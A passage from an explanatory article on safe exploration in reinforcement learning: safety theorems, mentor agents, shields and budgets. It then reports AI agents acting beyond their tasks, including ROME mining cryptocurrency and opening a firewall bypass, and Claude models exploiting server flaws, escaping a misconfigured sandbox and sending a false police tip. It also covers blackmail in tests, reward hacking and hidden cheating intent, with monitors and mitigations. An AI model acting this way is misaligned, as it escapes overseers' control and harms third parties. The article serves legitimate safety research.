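where V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. This asks less than low regret does. If the agent has fallen into a pit where every action gives 0, then V* is 0 as well, and the agent counts as optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches 1, so it can't expect near-maximal reward for ever. This assumption is called "No Heaven". Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent permanently stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

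The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent presses a certain button exactly seven times in its life, although it keeps getting the chance to press it again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1 for ever.
3. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never presses the button again.
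4. In the second world, pressing the button would always bring a value of 1, but the agent's actual value stays below that. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that world.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often, and the same argument applies to longer courses of action. If one of these has at least a probability ε > 0 of destroying the agent on each attempt, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. By this standard, a child who wonders whether jumping from a great height would let him fly, but never tries it, is not asymptotically optimal.

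### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption is mild, since few real tasks offer near-maximal reward forever. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review would try everything even without this assumption. The demand for optimality in every computable environment is much stronger. To meet it, the agent must allow for the possibility of very high rewards after the eighth press, even though nothing in its experience suggests them. If the designer knows that the button does the same thing every time, and the agent can use this fact, the proof no longer applies.

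"Inaccessible" also covers some harmless cases. A permanent railing around a stairwell makes one kind of fall inaccessible without stopping a robot from doing its work. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. That is plausible for a very capable agent, but less so for a warehouse robot. The theorem also sets no time limit, and even the simple 1/t agent above has a 24% chance of surviving a million steps.

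Ordinary methods such as PPO don't meet the definition of asymptotic optimality, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't show they are safe. An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by no longer exploring once it expects to lose more reward than it gains. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent should explore at the start, because one try raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the second action still gives 0 when tried at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1%, and the agent should give up on it. Like the Gittins agent, it may then miss a better action for ever.

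### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and over what the mentor might do. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

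Mentee has two guarantees. First, the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Second, its value in the long run at least matches the mentor's. It can do better than the mentor because it is free to use what it learns in ways the mentor doesn't.

In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee beat its mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

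Mentee explores safely, but it may still enter a trap while exploiting, because it wrongly expects a reward there. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by making the agent reluctant to risk the rewards it already gets. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring a large loss.

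Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. A new plan could earn 1 per step, but it might bring −1,000 instead. The agent rejects the plan if it estimates the chance of disaster to be above about one in 10,000. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, it lets a mentor act. The mentor also takes over at random times, with a probability that shrinks as t^(−1/3), so that the agent can discover strategies the mentor knows.

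Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. A kind of event is simple if a short program can recognise it, so the guarantee may not cover dangers that are complicated to describe. Both this agent and Mentee are idealised, because no computer can reason exactly over all computable environments.

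### Survival as a product

Plaut and colleagues avoid such reasoning and measure safety directly. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is

regret = mentor's product − agent's product.

If each step's payoff is the chance of surviving it, a payoff of 0.999 at every step gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000. Ordinary guarantees make the average loss per step shrink to zero as the run gets longer, but here the total loss must shrink to zero.

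The agent never observes a payoff, since in real life one sees whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking a mentor what to do. It can carry an answer over to similar cases under an assumption called *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

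for some constant L. For example, a drug dose that a doctor chose for a patient weighing 70 kg should be nearly as safe for a similar patient weighing 71 kg.

Even with this assumption, the agent can't be safe in general unless it keeps asking the mentor for help. Suppose situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of up to one in 20,000, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. If the agent may ask only 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is roughly one in 75,000, while the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret approaches 1 for any agent whose rate of asking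 falls to zero.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose instead that the policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An example is the class of rules "operate if the tumour is larger than some threshold", provided that an adversary can't choose every case exactly. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that does the following at each step:

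1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and give more weight to the rules in the class that agree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a rule at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
3. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, take it.
4. If not, ask the mentor.

The first two steps keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm each mistake can do. Total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

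### When actions have lasting effects

An agent can avoid catastrophe by never acting, so it must also be required to earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two doors. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it ignores a door, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. A proof that an agent will do well in such a world must therefore assume that the agent can recover from errors, has prior knowledge, or can get help.

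Their agent gets help from a mentor. They compare the two by running each separately from the same starting point. If the mentor picks the good door and the agent picks the bad one, the reward the agent misses at every later step counts against it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would count as a success behind either door. They prove that an agent with a low enough total chance of catastrophe also has low regret in this stricter sense. If its regret in the survival problem is R (with payoffs added instead of multiplied), it loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward over T steps. The result covers worlds with infinitely many states and no resets.

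The price is a large number of questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10. The agent must also reliably recognize unfamiliar situations, which is an unsolved problem. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

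If no mentor is available, the agent may be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that gets 0 if it abstains. If it acts, it can gain at most 1, but its loss can be unlimited. The agent experiments only in situations close enough to familiar ones to guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. If every situation is far from familiar ones, the agent can't safely learn when acting is better than abstaining.

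### Setting a budget for harm

Engineers usually give the agent some of the missing knowledge in advance. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the designer adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm. The agent then has to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. One common method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, and raises the penalty while the agent is over budget. The designer must know what counts as harm and how to measure it, but needn't know which actions cause it.

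*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01 per episode, the agent may crash once in every 100 episodes on average. Many methods also meet the limit only at the end of training, after the agent has learned about crashes by crashing. The approach is therefore better suited to limiting wear and tear than to preventing deaths.

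### Blocking dangerous actions

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out, and replaces or rejects the dangerous ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). In the example with ten actions, if the shield can identify the fatal one, the agent can explore the other nine freely.

Danger often begins before the accident itself. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Oh and colleagues therefore define the safe set as the largest set of states in which the agent can always remain safe. Their ideal filter changes an action only if it could take the agent out of this set. They prove that an agent training with this filter never has an accident. They also prove that it can eventually learn the best safe policy, since the filter blocks only actions that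 no safe policy could use.

The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the agent starts in the safe set. Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal and circling a track, with five runs each. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the attempt succeeded. It had no violations in either task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of danger, and had some violations but fewer than the two methods without a filter. Final rewards with the filters were at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. The violation counts exclude the earlier simulator training that produced the filters' emergency manoeuvres.

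Other recent results also depend on how much information the shield has at the start. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent on a slippery cliff above lava. With a shield computed before training, the agent had only a few safety violations. Without one, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tests a shield that checks whole manoeuvres instead of single actions, in a driving task with a military zone and a school to avoid. With a danger estimate trained in advance, violations were near zero. When the agent had to learn the estimate from its own violations, the shield couldn't prevent the first ones, but the agent still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two unshielded methods that reliably solved the task.

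### Growing outward from what is safe

If the designer knows only a few safe actions, the agent can start with those and extend the set of safe actions step by step. The SafeOpt method does this for settings such as the gain of a drone's controller. The designer must supply at least one safe setting and a limit on how fast performance can change between neighbouring settings.

Suppose performance must stay at or above 0.5, and it changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of gain. If the agent is confident that a gain of 10 gives at least 0.8, then every gain from 7 to 13 is safe. It tries 13. If the results show that performance there is at least 0.7, the safe region extends to 15. Among the safe gains that might be the best or might extend the region, the agent picks the one it is most uncertain about. It can never cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026),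 in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that methods of this kind have worked on real systems but usually handle only a few parameters.

*Conservative bandits* protect total reward instead of checking each action. The designer names a baseline arm with a known average reward, and the agent's total must always be at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step and the share is 90%. If an unfamiliar arm earns 0 in the worst case, the agent can make one exploratory pull for every nine pulls of the baseline. As the agent gathers evidence that a new arm earns good rewards, it can use that arm more often. This method suits a shop that can't afford a bad month, but it doesn't protect against a fatal action, because later rewards could never make up for one.

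Wendl and colleagues combine a known safe policy with exploration in a method called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it goes ahead if the estimate is 5 but switches to the safe policy if the estimate is 7. As the agent's model of the world improves, its estimates become less pessimistic and it switches less often.

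With high probability, the method provably stays within its budget throughout learning if the safe policy really is safe and the agent's uncertainty estimates are correct. The method also needs a reset after each episode. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, the agent started with a policy from a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It roughly doubled its reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

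### Counting accidents on a real robot

Robots that handle objects are harder to keep safe, because safety depends on contact forces and on what the cameras can see. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the wrong parts of a motherboard. A neural network estimates the risk of each action and how much relevant data supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little relevant data, a recovery policy moves the arm back to safety. The table gives averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

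| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robot learning (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 49 | 61% |
| Soft actor-critic with a cost penalty | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery based on a standard risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the data check | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

Checking for sparse data halved the number of unsafe events and improved the final result. Like Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the method gets help in unfamiliar situations, but its help comes from a policy that people trained in advance. This preparation required 200 recoveries that people demonstrated by remote control, 50 successful insertions and a set of recorded failures.

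Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations, and 15 unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. That rate may be tolerable with a USB connector, where people can also risk collecting failures on purpose, but it would not be tolerable in surgery.

### Practising in a simulator

An agent can make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, where a reset undoes them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that its agents entered no unsafe states in the real environment during training, because they practised entirely in a learned simulator. An ordinary method that trained in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached its best performance.

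Training in a simulator still requires knowledge of the dangers, because the simulator has to include them. If it leaves one out, the agent may learn to do something that will destroy it in the real world. A learned simulator also needs data about dangerous situations, which somebody has to collect. Developers can reduce these risks by combining methods, as Wendl and colleagues did when they used a simulator only to produce a cautious first policy.

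The same caution applies to safety results from simulators. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls during training for a simulated walking robot. Its method relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can itself fail. The method has not yet been tested on a physical robot, and the paper states that it does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

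## Does exploration explain harmful actions that nobody asked for, and how can they be prevented?

Shields and cost signals work only against dangers that somebody has anticipated. A designer may be able to anticipate the dangers of a robot arm, but a language model that can run commands on a computer can take far more actions than a designer could list. Some models have shown *unprompted harmful behaviour*, meaning harmful actions that neither their instructions nor their tasks called for. Reinforcement learning works by letting a model try things, so exploration is an obvious possible cause.

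### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source coding agent. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. Some looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and others like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a network error or a break-in, but the violations recurred in several training runs, with no clear pattern over time. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the commands that caused it.

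In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall's block on incoming traffic. The agent also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or required by the tasks.

The developers concluded that an agent can spontaneously produce dangerous behaviour during reinforcement learning, and called these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under such training. The logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but they don't show why. In their account of the incident, the developers don't report how often such actions occurred per episode, whether they became more common during training, or whether the episodes earned reward. They also don't report a comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, or evidence that the mining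 served any purpose for the agent.

### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

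Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. For example, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run the calculations anyway. Reading the code was exploration because it gave the model information it needed, but it was aimed at getting past an obstacle, unlike the random actions of an epsilon-greedy agent.

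Other cases look more like mistakes. While working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to monitoring notifications.

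Evaluations and everyday use don't normally change a model's weights, so exploration during training can't have directly caused Claude's actions, though it may have directly caused ROME's. In Claude's case, it can only have helped shape the policy that the models already had.

### Accident, reinforcement or existing disposition

A harmful action during training may be an accident of sampling that never earns reward. It may also start as an accident, earn reward and become more common. Or the text or examples the model trained on before reinforcement learning may have already disposed it to act that way. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

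| Explanation | Rate before reinforcement learning | Rate during reinforcement learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded accident | Very low | Stays low | No better than for similar episodes without the action |
| Rewarded accident | Very low | Rises | Better than for similar episodes without the action |
| Existing disposition | Already noticeable | May rise, fall or stay the same | Not needed to explain the action |

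Developers could test these predictions by running saved versions of the model, from before and during training, on the same tasks. They could also repeat part of the training and give no reward for episodes that contain the action. If the action still became more frequent, direct reinforcement could not be the whole explanation.

When a language model produces a harmful command by accident, the accident depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose the command is 20 tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce the command about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If earlier training has given each correct token a probability of 70%, the model produces it about once in 1,250 attempts. Chance determines whether the command appears on a particular occasion, but only because the model has already learned to write such commands, so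 an accident differs only in degree from a weak disposition to write them.

The explanations can also combine. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model predicts an AI model's habits of thought from how likely they were at the start and how strongly training selects for the behaviour they cause. Exploration connects these two factors because, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, it determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates.

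The ROME evidence fits none of the three explanations especially well. The violations recurred across runs, so a single freak sample is unlikely to have caused them. If reward had strengthened the behaviour, violations would probably have become more common later in each run, but the developers saw no clear pattern over time. The lack of a pattern is weak evidence, however, because a firewall catches only the traffic it recognises, and the mix of tasks may have changed during training.

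The evidence for existing dispositions is better in other cases. Claude models threatened blackmail in tests, and Anthropic attributes this to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A model can also acquire a disposition by imitating another model. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that blackmail in a contrived test came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training examples.

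### How to measure the pressure on a trait

To tell these explanations apart, developers need to measure whether each update makes a behaviour more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an episode shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the episode's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

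change in the trait's rate = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 1% of episodes contain a harmful action and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.01 × 1.5 − 0.01 = 0.005, so the rate rises to 1.5%. If the update changes the likelihood of episodes with and without the action by the same factor, the covariance is zero. The full equation also has a term for traits whose score changes with the model, such as a pattern in its internal states. That term is zero here because an action in a transcript is the same action whichever version of the model produced it.

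To estimate the covariance, a developer can:

1. Sample answers from the model before the update.
2. Score each answer for the trait.
3. Calculate how likely the old and new versions are to produce each answer, and divide the new probability by the old.
4. Calculate the covariance between these ratios and the scores.

Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt also contained a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained for 100 updates with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

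Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if it spreads although the reward function doesn't target it. In this experiment, following the hint may have spread partly because it earned reward itself, since a hint that is right half the time beats a blind guess among four options. Their simpler simulation avoids this problem because they gave the trait no effect on reward and only varied how common it was among good actions. The trait became more common when it was associated with good actions and less common when it was associated with bad ones.

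Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework with a similar purpose. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

Sampling-based measurements are least useful for rare behaviour. If an action occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no examples, and the estimated covariance will be zero whether training is making the action more or less common. OpenAI therefore also uses automated auditors, which change tasks and environments to provoke rare failures. During reinforcement learning, it tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause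 a run.

### How one shortcut can spread

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A model that learns to cheat this way may start to misbehave in other ways too. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in November 2025 with reward hacking in the company's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reported some misalignment from reward hacking outside production training in their follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

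Direct reinforcement can't fully explain this spread, because training rewarded only the cheating. The network must have generalised what it learned to other situations. A model did the same in the text puzzles described earlier, when it learned to switch tools at an obstacle where it had never tried switching. Generalisation helped the model there, but it can also turn one discovered shortcut into a wider problem.

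Cheating learned in training may also lead to bad behavior only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many tasks in such environments are malformed or impossible, so they mainly reward cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of collected examples. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

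Hacker Opus seems to have learned a habit limited to graded tasks, whereas models in some earlier experiments became generally immoral after training on insecure code. The narrower habit is less dangerous, but ordinary safety tests may miss it.

A model might also come to care about whatever produces reward. To look for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI used made-up documents to teach models what their grader and other authorities, such as users or the law, each favored. They then tracked whom the models tried to please after different amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

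The variety of training tasks could be one reason why results differ. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. This is plausible because training reinforces a way of thinking that earns reward on every task more often than a trick that works on only one. But a toy model can't show how diverse the tasks would need to be for this to happen in a real language model.

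### Confined training environments

If an agent may try something harmful, developers can train it in a *sandbox*, a computer environment cut off from everything the agent could damage. ROME's developers built a system that gives each task its own sandbox and can limit the sandbox's network access. To confine an agent, developers have to predict the routes by which its actions could affect anything outside the sandbox, but not the harmful actions themselves.

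A simple setup mistake can make a sandbox fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. In that many episodes, even an action with a probability of one in a million would occur about 480 times.

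Developers can add a second barrier inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier resembles a shield, but it detects a general kind of behaviour instead of using a map of dangerous states. It can miss attempts unlike those it learned to recognise.

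Confinement also has drawbacks. After its October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, so it can no longer use them to observe how a model behaves on real websites. A sandbox also limits only the effects of an action, so if an attempt to get past a restriction earns reward inside the sandbox, the model can learn to do the same outside it.

### Closing loopholes that earn reward

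Developers can stop reinforcing a shortcut by fixing the task or test that rewards it. Impossible tasks need particular attention. Suppose that on a solvable task, a model cheats in 1% of attempts, solves the task honestly in 50%, and fails in the rest. Cheating and solving the task honestly earn the same reward, but an update strengthens the honest solution much more because it is far more common. With the simple policy-gradient rule used earlier and a learning rate of 1, one update lowers the cheating rate from 1% to about 0.98%.

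If the task is impossible, the honest attempts all fail and the same update raises the probability of the cheat to about 1.02%. Each update is small, but repeated updates push the two models further apart. GRPO speeds this up because it gives a rare success in a group of failures an especially large advantage, and it treats a cheat the same as a real solution if both pass the test. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the tendency of common behaviour to gain more from training a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. This dynamic can help a model that starts out mostly honest stay that way, but only on tasks where honest attempts can succeed.

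ROME's developers used four checks to try to remove flawed tasks. Simple rules rejected malformed commands, a language model checked whether the tests matched the problem, a sandbox run confirmed that the solution worked, and experts inspected a sample of the results. Another program looked for tests that a solution could pass without meeting the real objective. These checks take computing power and expert time, and they may reject some good tasks. They also do little about actions like ROME's mining, unless those actions occur in episodes that earn reward.

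Penalising a model for stating its intent to cheat can make cheating harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The Price equation helps explain this result. The penalty made episodes that openly discussed a cheat less likely, which favoured episodes that cheated silently. Baker and colleagues advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

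### Training on safe examples

Developers can show a model examples of safe behaviour instead of waiting for the model to discover it. After the mining incident, ROME's developers built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task in which changing protected system files looks like a convenient way to finish. They then produced example runs that avoided the hazards, to use in further training.

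Good behaviour can spread from one area to another, just as cheating can. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. These conversations made up a small share of the reinforcement learning data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for problems such as deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. The trained traits were harder to undo with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning.

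Explaining the intended values to a model can also help. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study led by Chloe Li, in which models read documents about their intended values before training on examples of good behaviour. The researchers tested them in scenarios where an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The researchers haven't tested whether this effect survives later reinforcement learning, which could reward a model for breaking its rules.

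Deleting bad examples often works poorly. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which removing the examples did not eliminate blackmail, but replacing them with a different teacher model's answers to the same prompts did. Traces of the unwanted behaviour apparently remained in data that looked harmless. Safe examples therefore need to come from a source without the problem, which may be hard to find for a new kind of harm.

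### Limits on drift from the starting model

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty is usually a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the same measure that appears in the Lai–Robbins bound. The best policy under this combined objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β).

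Suppose that on one task, only a cheat earns reward, and the model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 of using it. On another task, only an honest solution earns reward, and its starting probability is 1 in 100. Each earns a reward of 1. The table shows how probable each becomes if training reaches this best policy.

| β | Cheat | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% |
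| 0.5 | 0.07% | 7% |

With a weak penalty, the model ends up mostly cheating, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevents most of the useful learning. The middle setting works fairly well only because the model initially produced the honest solution a hundred times as often as the cheat. If a developer wants the model to discover a solution that the starting model almost never produces, the penalty will suppress that solution as strongly as it suppresses an equally rare cheat.

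If a harmful action is already common in the starting model and doesn't affect reward, a penalty for drifting from that model tends to keep the action at its original rate. Limiting drift therefore works better against harmful actions that the model tries by accident and is rewarded for than against those it inherited from pretraining.

### Changing the instructions during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes what a model learns about itself from taking a shortcut. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable in this exercise. They remove this permission when people use the model. They hope the model learns to follow its instructions, even when those permit a shortcut, rather than to ignore what people want.

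On a task with a flawed test, a model that wants to follow instructions earns 0 if it declines to cheat, while one that wants a high score cheats and earns 1. Training then favours the desire for a high score. If the prompt permits exploiting the flaw, both motives can lead to a reward of 1, so reward no longer favours the desire for a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise says that such prompts can help aligned motivations compete under selection.

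The drawback of inoculation is that the model still practises the shortcut and may get better at it. Inoculation also depends on the model connecting the shortcut with the permission. Hacker Opus shows that a model's cheating can be largely confined to one context, but also that anyone who recreates that context can bring the cheating back. If developers know how to fix the test, fixing it is safer than permitting the model to exploit it. Inoculation is more useful for flaws they suspect but haven't found.

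### Exploring in training and fixing the policy in use

Developers can also let an agent explore only during training. In reinforcement learning, the *behaviour policy* chooses actions and collects data, and the *target policy* is the one the agent is learning. In Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, the behaviour policy sometimes acts at random, while the target policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Developers can run the behaviour policy in a sandbox and release only the target policy, which makes no random choices.

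This separation is much weaker in language models. Methods such as GRPO learn from the model's own samples, so the policy that explores is nearly the same as the one that learns. In ROME's training system, the copy that acts can be slightly older than the copy that learns, because training updates continue while long episodes run. The developers limit this gap and discard samples that are too old. There is also no exploration rule to switch off after training, because the probabilities that produced varied attempts during training also produce the answers users see.

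Freezing a model's weights stops new accidents from becoming habits, but it doesn't make existing habits safe. A model that takes a harmful action in one task in 100,000 will do so about 100 times in ten million tasks, even if its weights never change. Always taking the most probable token would prevent some rare actions, but not one that training has made the most probable response to an obstacle. A model with frozen weights can also explore within a single task by using what it has just learned, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it read the university's script.

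A fixed policy also can't correct itself. The developers have to notice the problem, retrain the model and test it again. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI warns that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

Such policies still cheat in tests of leading models, at very different rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the rates of reward hacking over 25 scenarios that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

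Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the rate applied independently to each. The rate in ordinary work may be very different, because these scenarios test specifically for cheating. Most cheats also do far less harm than opening a hole in a firewall. We can't tell from these results which safety measures account for the differences between models. But modern developers all rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and their models' cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, which suggests that exploration doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.
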